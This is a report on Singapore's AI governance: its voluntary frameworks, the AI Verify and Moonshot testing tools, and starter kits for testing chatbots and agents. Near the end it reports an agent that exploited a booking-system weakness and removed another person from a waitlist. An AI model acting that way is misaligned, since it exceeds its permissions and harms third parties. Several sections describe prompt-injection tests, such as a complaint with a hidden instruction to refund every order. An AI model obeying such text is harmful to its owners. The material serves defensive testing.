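# Singapore's AI testing, its AI diplomacy, and whether it could serve an international AI regime

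## What is Singapore's approach to governing AI, and who carries it out?

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through voluntary guidelines and technical tests, and has no general AI law. Government agencies publish guides on how companies should build and use AI, offer free software for testing it, and leave most enforcement to broader laws, such as those on data protection. This was still the approach in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), though the law firm saw a sharper emphasis that year on AI agents, testing and cyber resilience.

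Lawyers call guidance of this kind soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and declarations that shape conduct but are not legally binding. Singapore's best-known example is the Model AI Governance Framework, a series of guides that began in 2019. It now has separate versions for traditional AI, generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and agentic AI (systems that plan and use tools to take actions with limited human direction). Singapore also has AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software toolkit.

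Evaluation, assurance and verification are all forms of checking, and people often use the words loosely. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as asking a chatbot the same questions in English and Malay and comparing the answers. Assurance is evidence, usually from tests and audits, that gives a buyer or user grounds to trust a system. A bank might hire a testing firm to provide it before launching a chatbot, and both would want the test to work. Verification, in the arms-control sense, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an international commitment. An inspector might look for a hidden, prohibited training run, and the government under inspection may want the inspector to fail.

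### The institutions

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets AI policy and answers for it in parliament. Until mid-2024 it was the Ministry of Communications and Information, so older documents refer to it as MCI. Josephine Teo has led it under both names. According to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a National AI Council under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has given strategic direction since February 2026.

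Most of the frameworks and tests come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), formed in 2016. IMDA is a statutory board, a public body set up by its own act of parliament that works under a ministry with some independence. It both promotes and regulates industry; on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, it describes its job as building a digital economy and fostering growth in the technology and media sectors, together with "progressive regulations". The agency behind Singapore's AI tests is therefore also meant to help the AI industry grow, which is ordinary for an economic agency but more awkward for one that has to judge the industry impartially.

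The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the AI Verify toolkit, is a not-for-profit body and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. Teo announced it in June 2023, with seven companies and organisations as its first premier members, according to IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). By May 2026 it had more than 250 corporate members worldwide, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, that month's revision of the National AI Strategy. The foundation's *About the Foundation* page lists a "neutral platform" for open collaboration on testing as part of its mission. The foundation can be neutral among its member companies, but because IMDA owns it, it is not independent of the Singapore government.

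The research side is based at a university. In July 2021 IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's research funder, promised S$50 million over five years for digital trust capabilities, according to IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). Teo launched the resulting Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) describes the launch alongside the introduction of AI Verify to partners abroad. The Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* reports that IMDA chose Nanyang Technological University to establish the centre. The grant started on 1 October 2022. If spent evenly, it comes to about S$10 million a year, which must also cover work on privacy, data sharing and digital identity. By comparison, MDDI says the state has committed over S$1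 billion to public AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030.

On 22 May 2024 IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), according to the centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Several governments had already begun to set up such institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute says that IMDA develops baseline policy and represents it to foreign governments and their institutes, while the centre leads the technical work in partnership with IMDA. The institute's testing concentrates on how models behave across languages and cultures and on the risks of AI agents, and it has run exercises with its counterparts in Japan, Canada and South Korea.

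The Cyber Security Agency, formed in 2015 as part of the Prime Minister's Office, deals with cyberattacks, including attempts by outsiders to break into an AI system, corrupt it or turn it against its owner. The government issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, and a year later the agency released an addendum on AI agents for public consultation, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes. Sector regulators add their own guidance, with the Monetary Authority of Singapore covering banks and insurers and the Ministry of Health covering medicine.

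### The government's reasons

In July 2023 Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, asked whether Singapore would study setting up a body to regulate AI. MCI (2023) answered that AI was fast becoming a general-purpose technology with uses in many sectors, that no single regulatory approach would fit them all, and that the government could not anticipate every risk. The argument against a single approach has some force, because a credit-scoring model and a hospital's scan reader fail in different ways, and the people who can spot those failures work for different regulators.

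Ministers also say existing laws already cover many of the harms. MDDI (2025) cited the acts on data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting, and narrower measures such as one on manipulated election content. Teo had made the same argument in May 2024, when she said Singapore was "not starting at ground zero". Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* treats that remark as the starting point of the country's approach.

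Another reason for holding back is that the tests are still immature. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, a member asked whether IMDA would make content filters and digital watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it would update its policies as they matured. There is a good case for waiting, because a legal duty to be safe means little if nobody can measure compliance, and a duty to pass one particular test may write a bad test into law. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because some tests will be immature for as long as AI systems keep changing.

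Voluntary rules also let the government learn before it legislates. The Singapore government wrote in its strategy update that it would not hesitate to legislate where necessary and effective, but had found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks and sectoral guidance. Asked what would make legislation necessary, MDDI (2026) said in July that it would depend on how people deploy the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm, but it set no thresholds. Two months earlier, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim had asked what would lead the government to turn the voluntary agentic AI framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that it would keep monitoring, consulting and adjusting, but did not name a trigger. Companies therefore cannot tell from the published policy when a recommendation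 will become mandatory.

New guidance has remained voluntary. In July 2026 IMDA published transparency guidelines for chatbots, which Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026) described as helpful to consumers. MDDI later told parliament that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline.

The government's position on legislation loosened during 2026. The May strategy update committed it to assessing the need for a "horizontal" AI law, one that applies across all sectors. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to board, and wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore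 studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). None of this is a promise to legislate. When Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, responded on 4 November to a proposal for a national registry of AI agents, her answer was still to work with industry, build on emerging standards and see whether a registry might eventually be needed (AsiaOne, 2026, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*).

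### The commercial interest

Singapore depends on AI models that others build. Its own public models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, serve Southeast Asian languages that the big developers have neglected, but no one counts them as frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The national research supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, has 320 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. This dependence came up in parliament in July 2026, when a member raised a US order that barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) answered that most uses in Singapore did not need frontier models, that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access to them, and that the country would spread its reliance across several providers.

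The ministry did not connect this dependence with its preference for soft law, but the two are clearly related. The European Union can place heavy duties on foreign developers because few of them can afford to leave its market. Singapore's market is small enough that developers could leave, so cooperation is safer. In June 2026, IMDA entered a partnership with Microsoft on AI safety, which both presented as necessary because AI was moving too fast for any single organisation to manage, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026).

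Singapore hopes to offer a place where companies can deploy AI and customers will trust the result. The regulatory news service MLex reported the view that Singapore's advantage lies in trusted governance, regulatory alignment and rapid deployment rather than in building frontier-scale models. The government has been open about its commercial motive. When IMDA announced the S$50 million for digital trust in 2021, it said it expected the global market for digital trust services to grow exponentially. Under the 2026 strategy update, Singapore aims to become a regional hub for AI testing and assurance. The update also names four priority sectors for AI (advanced manufacturing, finance, transport and trade links, and healthcare) that together made up around 40% of the economy in 2025. A faulty system can do serious damage in any of these sectors, so buyers have reason to ask for proof that it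 works.

A public agency's backing can make a safety evaluation more credible. Lee Gang, who runs the Singapore AI company ELGO AI, said in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* that clients ask how they can know an evaluation is credible, and that the names of AI Verify and IMDA are enough to convince them. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation began accrediting testing firms, starting with AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that each accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing.

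According to the Tech for Good Institute, Singapore's approach rests on the premise that trust a company can demonstrate can achieve part of what a comprehensive statute might otherwise achieve. How large a part is harder to say. Lee Gang also told IMDA that most providers "just develop and launch", and that perhaps one in ten even asks how to evaluate a system properly. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, through which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation match companies with specialist testers, had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. This gave the testers useful experience, but the applications are a small sample of the AI in use. Companies also choose whether to take part, so the sandbox provides the least information about those with the most to hide.

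Singapore's approach also has diplomatic benefits. According to the strategy update, the European Union has enacted comprehensive regulation while the United States has turned towards deregulation, and partners who can bring different sides together are becoming more valuable. As a trading state, Singapore needs to be welcoming to companies from all sides, and foreign firms can use its AI tests without submitting to a Singaporean AI law. Lam Kwok Yan, who heads the Digital Trust Centre, told IMDA that most people consider Singapore "a neutral, trusted partner", but the centre benefits from that reputation, and foreign governments may see Singapore differently.

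### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First Model AI Governance Framework | MCI |
| July 2021 | S$50 million for digital trust | IMDA |
| June 2022 | Digital Trust Centre; AI Verify | IMDA |
| June 2023 | AI Verify Foundation | IMDA |
| December 2023 | National AI Strategy 2.0 | MDDI |
| May 2024 | Singapore AISI | Digital Trust Centre |
| 2024 | Framework for generative AI | Singapore government |
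| October 2024 | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Singapore government |
| April 2025 | First International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety | Singapore government |
| October 2025 | Draft addendum on securing agentic AI | HSF Kramer |
| January 2026 | Framework for agentic AI | HSF Kramer |
| February 2026 | National AI Council | MDDI |
| May 2026 | Strategy update; second scientific exchange | Singapore government |
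| June 2026 | IMDA–Microsoft safety partnership | CNA |
| July 2026 | Chatbot transparency guidelines | Singapore Business Review |
| September 2026 | Foreign minister's AI proposals at the UN | The minister's statement |
| October 2026 | Agentic testing guide; tester accreditation; cyber resilience taskforce | AsiaOne |
| November 2026 | Parliamentary statement on AI agents | AsiaOne |

Singapore will chair ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2027, and Lau told parliament that it intends to use the year to strengthen AI testing and assurance in the region, with common tools for agentic AI. The foreign minister went much further at the UN, proposing that states explore a framework convention on AI safeguards and saying that they may need a new international institution. Such a convention could grow into an international AI regime, a set of binding rules on advanced AI among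 states with institutions to apply them. Somebody would then have to test the models and check that governments were complying. Singapore built its tests so that companies could sell and use AI with confidence, and it is an open question whether the same system could serve an international regime.

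## What do the Model AI Governance Frameworks ask of companies?

The frameworks ask companies to decide who is responsible for an AI system, work out how it could harm people, and keep a person involved where the harm could be serious. The later guides build on the earlier ones without replacing them, so a bank that deploys an agent today still has reason to read the 2020 text on traditional AI.

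### Traditional AI: the 2019 framework and its 2020 revision

The government launched the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and the second a year later. IMDA, which by law serves as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published the framework in that role. The second edition (2020) has two guiding principles. Decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's safety and well-being come first in its design and use. PDPC concedes that no company can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asks companies to get as close as they can.

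The guide has four areas of practice. Under internal governance, a company gives named staff responsibility for its AI and handles AI risks through its normal risk management. Mastercard, for example, scores each proposed use of AI and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its data, privacy and security chiefs, while low-risk projects go straight to development. Operations management covers how a company chooses, trains and maintains its models, including the quality of their data. Communication with stakeholders means telling customers and staff how the company uses AI and giving them a way to respond.

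The remaining area, human involvement, is the best-known part of the framework. PDPC describes three levels:

- **Human in the loop:** the AI recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to suggest diagnoses.
- **Human over the loop:** the AI runs while a person supervises and can take over, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- **Human out of the loop:** the AI decides and nobody can override it, as with product recommendations in an online shop.

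To choose a level, a company uses PDPC's two-by-two grid to assess how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe that harm would be. In PDPC's example, an online shop that recommends food can leave people out of the loop even if bad recommendations are common, because shoppers can ignore them and little harm results. *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), PDPC's short companion guide, reduces the method to a single scale on which human involvement rises with the severity and probability of harm.

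The shop is an easy case, as PDPC acknowledges. The grid does not settle how to treat a harm that is severe but very unlikely, and each company defines "harm" and estimates the probabilities for itself. The 2020 edition added some guidance, telling companies to consider whether they can reverse the harm and whether a person could realistically intervene, which is impossible in high-speed trading. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises companies to ensure that a person can take control or that the system can shut down safely.

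### Generative AI: the 2024 framework

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) therefore addresses model developers and governments as well as deployers, the companies that build or offer applications on top of a model. It arranges its nine "dimensions" by topic and often refers to industry in general, so the division in this table is approximate.

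| Dimension | Model developer | Deployer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Lead in dividing up responsibility | Get open models from reputable platforms | Consider updating liability law |
| Data | Check training data for quality and bias | Same, if it trains a model | Clarify privacy law; foster dialogue on copyright |
| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt safety practices; disclose test results and limits | Test for the intended use | Set risk thresholds for extra oversight |
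| Incident reporting | Let outsiders report flaws, then fix them | Report and remedy incidents | Receive reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and assurance | Use outside testers | Use outside testers | Help build a pool of qualified testers |
| Security | Build security in from the start | Filter unsafe prompts | – |
| Content provenance | Watermark or label AI output | Keep the labels intact | Work with publishers; inform the public |
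| Safety and alignment research | Develop better-aligned models | – | Cooperate through AI safety institutes |
| AI for public good | Limit environmental impact | Train workers | Widen access; improve public services |

The approach to accountability follows cloud computing, where the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs on top. The foundation bases disclosure on food labels. A developer would use a standard form to state what data it used, how it tested the model, which risks remain and what the model is for, so that buyers can compare products.

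The AI Verify Foundation wrote that the two main testing methods, standard question sets and "red teaming" (in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave), "still fall far short" of a robust assessment, and that tools for testing dangerous capabilities were lacking. It also said an accreditation scheme for testers might come "eventually", and it started one in October 2026.

### Agentic AI: the 2026 framework

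Josephine Teo launched the agentic framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The revision added risks from agents that interact with one another, advice on outside suppliers, and ways to detect staff who approve everything an agent proposes.

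IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks companies to do four things. The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. This assessment extends the 2020 grid by adding specific factors for each axis. Impact is greater if an agent can see sensitive data, change records or do things that are hard to undo. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex, or if the agent plans its own steps or reads untrusted material from outside. The company then restricts the agent to the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits in the software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may stop following or an attacker may bypass.

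Companies should also make people meaningfully accountable by dividing duties among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and writing suppliers' obligations into contracts. IMDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Companies should also use technical controls, with tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. Finally, they should tell users what an agent can do and train the employees who work with it.

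Dayos, a Singapore software company, shows how a firm might apply this. It sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with audits every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

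### Example: an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent that can read customer records and issue refunds. IMDA does not discuss this exact case, but most of its advice applies directly. The agent would be high-risk on several factors because it would handle personal data, pay out money and read messages from strangers. The retailer should first ask whether ordinary software with fixed rules could do the job.

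If the company goes ahead, it should give the agent its own identity, registered to a person or department. The agent should have read-only access, limited to the records it needs for the customer it is serving. It should issue refunds through a tool that accepts only an order number and an amount, and rejects anything above a fixed limit. Its authority should expire with the session and never exceed that of the employee who granted it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, went further with its payroll agent, which works from reference numbers and never sees salaries or bank details.

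IMDA cites payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need human approval, but it also describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The retailer might therefore let the agent pay a S$40 refund without approval but send a S$400 refund to an employee, along with anything unusual, such as a customer's fifth claim in a week. The approval request should be short and state the risk. If nobody is available to approve it, the agent should not pay. The retailer should also track how often reviewers reject refunds and how long they take, because someone who approves hundreds in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading the requests.

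The logs should show what the agent planned, which records it opened, which tools it used, how much it paid and who approved the payment. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. An attempt to open another customer's file should trigger an alert, and a serious alert should stop the agent until a person has investigated.

Before launch, the retailer should test whether the agent pays the right amount, follows the refund policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. It should run these tests in a realistic copy of the system where no real money moves, and repeat them many times because an agent can respond differently to the same request. Some tests should simulate attacks, such as a complaint with a hidden instruction to refund every order. To check for data leaks, the retailer could copy a test that Knovel Engineering ran on an agent at the property company City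 Developments Limited. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas, and asked indirect questions to see whether the agent would reveal information the user had no right to see.

If a second agent protects revenue, the retailer should test the two together, since one may offer refunds to end complaints quickly while the other blocks those refunds. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that a starter kit IMDA released in October 2026 covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

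The retailer should start small, keep testing after launch and review the system whenever the underlying model changes. Customers should know from the start that they are dealing with an agent, and how to reach a person. Staff should remain able to process refunds by hand in case the agent fails.

### Evidence of uptake and effect

There is little evidence on how many companies follow the frameworks, and even less on whether the frameworks reduce harm. Most of it is examples from named companies. Computer Weekly reported in 2020 that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had aligned an anti-money-laundering model with the first framework and used the harm grid, choosing human-over-the-loop supervision. The 2026 framework includes more than a dozen case studies, from companies including OCBC, Tencent and Workday. These show that large firms can apply the advice, but IMDA invited companies to submit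 them, and companies are unlikely to submit cases in which an agent failed.

The case studies also focus on savings in money and time, which don't show whether the framework reduced harm. Dayos reports saving US$121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither gives an error rate, and none of the case studies compares harm before and after a company adopted the framework. The most useful safety findings come from a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, in which an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details it should have left out. The trial shows that testing can find faults, but not that other companies are doing such testing.

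MDDI (2026) told parliament that IMDA had published data on AI adoption every year since 2023, but there seems to be no comparable data on adoption of the frameworks. International data suggest that uptake may be low. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covered almost 3,000 companies worldwide, and only 13% aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework, according to Altiorem's summary of the study. That figure is not specific to Singapore or its frameworks.

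### Does it matter that the frameworks are voluntary?

The guides are voluntary, and the companies that ignore them may be the ones that most need them. Even a company that follows them has a lot of freedom, because IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the risk that remains after its precautions is tolerable. In the refund example, the retailer would make that decision, although its customers would bear much of the harm from a data leak.

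Companies also had a large part in writing the advice. In February 2024 Jean See, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether the government would extend consultation on the generative AI framework to workers and consumer groups, according to MCI (2024). The 2026 framework's acknowledgements name dozens of companies, some professional bodies and the state's consumer regulator, but no recognisable trade union or consumer association.

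Companies that follow the frameworks must still obey existing law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do. PDPC told companies in 2020 that following its framework would help them demonstrate responsible data practices, so a company that ignores it may find it harder to defend itself after an incident.

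The main argument for voluntary guides is that they can be revised quickly. IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020) called the first framework a "living document", and IMDA substantially revised the agentic one within four months. According to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), Teo argued at a summit in India in February 2026 for preparing in advance rather than regulating in reaction to events. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that by October the government was again reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. The need for quick revision is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to keep everything voluntary. A short law could require companies to assess and limit the risks of their agents, and leave the details to a code that IMDA can revise as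 often as needed.

Defenders can also point to sector regulators, whose power over companies is greater than the influence of IMDA's guides. MCI cited the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which it said align closely with the national frameworks. But the authority issued those principles in November 2018, two months before the first framework, so the similarity is better evidence that regulators were thinking along the same lines than that they helped spread the framework.

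Procurement could have a stronger effect, because the government can require its suppliers to follow the frameworks without passing a new law. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has applied much of the advice on agentic AI to its own coding assistants. It began with its own staff and low-risk systems, and plans to extend the tools to other agencies and then to outside contractors. The government also subsidises AI tools that IMDA has approved for small businesses, and Conventus Law reports that it plans to raise AI's share of the approved products from 30% to 50%. There is little public evidence that either programme requires suppliers to follow the frameworks.

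## How does AI Verify test an AI system?

A company using AI Verify answers a checklist about how it builds and runs its AI, and backs its answers with documents. AI Verify's software then measures how the model behaves and puts the answers and test results into a report. IMDA and PDPC launched AI Verify in May 2022 for traditional AI, such as models that score loan applications, and made the code public in June 2023.

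Language models needed different tests, so more tools followed. Project Moonshot runs tests on chatbots and similar applications, and two Starter Kits advise companies on which tests to run and how to read the results. Despite its name, AI Verify provides assurance rather than verification in the arms-control sense. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes the tool's purpose as checking the "claimed performance" of AI systems. Either the company or an outside assessor can do the checking.

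### The checklist

The framework has eleven principles, and for each it lists outcomes the company should achieve, processes for achieving them and evidence that the processes exist. Under transparency, for example, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* includes the outcome that users and others affected by a system learn about its purpose, limits and risks. One process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each check.

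The original checklist had 85 checks. The foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025, and the current version has 106.

| Principle | What the company should show | Checks | Software test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected get the information they need | 15 | No |
| Explainability | It can identify the factors behind a decision | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | The system is consistent, and others could repeat its results | 10 | No |
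| Safety | It has found and reduced the risks of harm | 17 | No |
| Security | It protects the system from intrusion and tampering | 14 | No |
| Robustness | The system copes with attacks and unexpected input | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | It knows where its data came from and how good it is | 4 | No |
| Accountability | People inside the company answer for the system | 14 | No |
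| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise and control the system | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | The system benefits society and the environment | 6 | No |

A "yes" means the company has a document, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. A company can have an excellent policy on human oversight but give its reviewers ten seconds per case. Safety has the most checks of any principle, but in the original toolkit it is assessed only through documents.

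### The software tests

To run the software tests, a company loads a saved copy of its model, test data, and settings such as which characteristics to treat as sensitive. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit tests models that work on images or tables of data. It feeds in examples and analyses the outputs without examining the model's internal workings.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the results for an invented company with a mock model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The company answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary page also records that all three technical tests ran successfully, even though the model did rather badly, because "successfully" means only that the software finished the tests.

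The explainability test uses SHAP values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. In the sample, loan amount and income contribute most, and gender and race rank fourth and fifth of eight inputs. The accompanying advice covers how much of this list the company should share with its stakeholders, but doesn't warn about the influence of gender and race.

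To test robustness, the software alters the test data in ways meant to change the model's answers, then compares the model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. In its commentary, the foundation calls the drop large and suggests training the model on noisier data. The starting accuracy is also poor, since random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no predictions right, but the robustness test measures only the drop.

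The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, in this case by gender. The sample shows gaps of 0.6 to 4 percentage points on the two measures the company selected. Ideally the gap would be close to zero, but the foundation sets no limit. If the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable, the report recommends no further action.

### Example: a loan model that treats two groups differently

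Suppose a lender tests its model on 800 past applicants from two groups and knows which of them were good borrowers (people who would repay).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 400 | 200 |
| Good borrowers wrongly rejected | 40 | 36 |
| Bad borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Bad borrowers wrongly approved | 20 | 20 |

If "positive" means a good borrower, a wrongly rejected good borrower is a false negative. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives the formula that AI Verify uses:

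False negative rate = false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

For Group A, this is 40 ÷ 400, or 10%. For Group B, it is 36 ÷ 200, or 18%. The gap is 8 percentage points, so a good borrower in Group B is almost twice as likely to be turned away, even though the model rejected more good borrowers from Group A in total. Because the sample is fairly small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from about 2 to 14 points. The lender can be reasonably sure that there is a gap, but can't be sure how large it is.

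The lender might also measure the false positive rate, the share of bad borrowers it approves. This is 20% for both groups, so the gap is zero and the model looks fair by this measure, even though it looks unfair by another on the same data.

The toolkit offers ten such measures, and AI Verify Foundation provides a decision tree for choosing among them. The choice depends on whether the company cares most about equal representation, correct predictions or wrong ones, whose treatment concerns it most, and how heavily the final decision depends on the model. No measure can avoid the trade-off, because when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model cannot equalise the two error rates and the share of approved borrowers who repay all at once. The decision tree's questions are sensible, but the company answers them itself, and a lender that worries mainly about bad loans could end up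 with the measure on which its model looks perfect.

The data are also incomplete. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it rarely knows how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It has to estimate this number or approve some doubtful applicants as an experiment.

### Moonshot and the Starter Kit for language models

Software can count a loan model's mistakes because the model gives one of two answers, but a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. The original toolkit could not test language models. Moonshot, which IMDA launched in 2024, tests them with benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and automated red teaming, in which software generates the attacks. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects an application, enters the access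 key that lets Moonshot send it messages, and chooses a risk to test.

Moonshot then marks the answers. A fixed rule is enough for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, testers often use another language model as a judge. This is fast and cheap, but the judge can share the weaknesses of the model it is marking. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample of the judge's decisions.

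IMDA published the Starter Kit in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies. It is voluntary and covers five risks.

| Risk | Example of a test | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions with known answers | Share of claims that are correct; share of required facts included |
| Bias in decisions | Change only the gender on a CV | Share of decisions that change |
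| Undesirable content | Ask for hateful or illegal material | Share of unacceptable answers |
| Data leakage | Try to extract customer records | How often, and how easily, data leaks |
| Adversarial prompts | Hide an instruction in a document | Share of attacks that succeed |

A company first identifies the risks that matter and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests and analyses the results. It starts by testing the whole application from the outside, as a user would. It can also test components such as the filters or the document search separately, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, a chatbot may retrieve the wrong document and still answer correctly from what the model learned in training, but the same fault may cause a wrong answer next time.

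IMDA says no single baseline could suit every application, since an error in a poem matters less than an error in a diagnosis. It advises companies to set their thresholds before testing, so that they cannot change them to suit the results. A company might require the application to match a human worker, a competitor or the application's previous version. For the gravest harms, such as child abuse material, the company should accept no failures on the benchmark.

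Litmus, a testing service that GovTech built for government agencies, for example, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could fail 80 prompts and still pass. GovTech justifies this threshold by saying that most users are not attackers and that no application can resist every attack. But a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

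### Example: a chatbot that leaks nothing in 300 trials

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to extract customer data from a chatbot, and none succeeds. The chatbot's true leak rate may still be above zero. A chatbot that leaks on average once in every 200 attempts would show no leaks in about 22% of such tests.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an upper bound. If the chatbot leaks with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of no leaks in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

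(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a leak gives a quick approximation, known as the rule of three. If the chatbot received 10,000 similar requests a day, a leak rate at the upper bound would mean about 100 leaks a day. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a leak.

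Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a test needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of producing at least one failure. The Starter Kit incorrectly gives a figure of roughly 10,000, which IMDA took from a guest article by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. A test of that size has only about a 63% chance of producing a failure.

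Even the 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the chatbot will receive in use. Independence is hard to achieve when testers generate prompts in bulk. In one case in the Starter Kit, the testing firm AIDX used language models to turn 68 questions from the software company Fourtitude into 680 adversarial prompts. If a chatbot passed all 680 and the prompts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. But if the ten versions of each question always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to only 68 trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

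The more serious problem is that the test prompts may not resemble the ones the system meets in use. Three hundred attempts in English are little evidence of how it would handle an attack in Malay, or an instruction hidden in an uploaded file. Attackers also keep trying prompts until one works, then reuse and share it, so a weakness that ordinary users would almost never find can be exploited often. The result also applies only to the version tested, and IMDA calls tests before deployment a "snapshot".

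### Testing agents

An agent's final result may look fine even if something went wrong along the way. When IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability on 14 October 2026, he cited an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a booking could miss this.

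AsiaOne reported that the kit has four steps. The company identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results together with the agent's logs, and keeps monitoring and retesting the agent after launch. The logs let a tester follow a task from start to finish. Chee reported that the checks include whether the agent took unauthorised actions, respected its permissions and stayed within its boundaries, and whether the safeguards worked.

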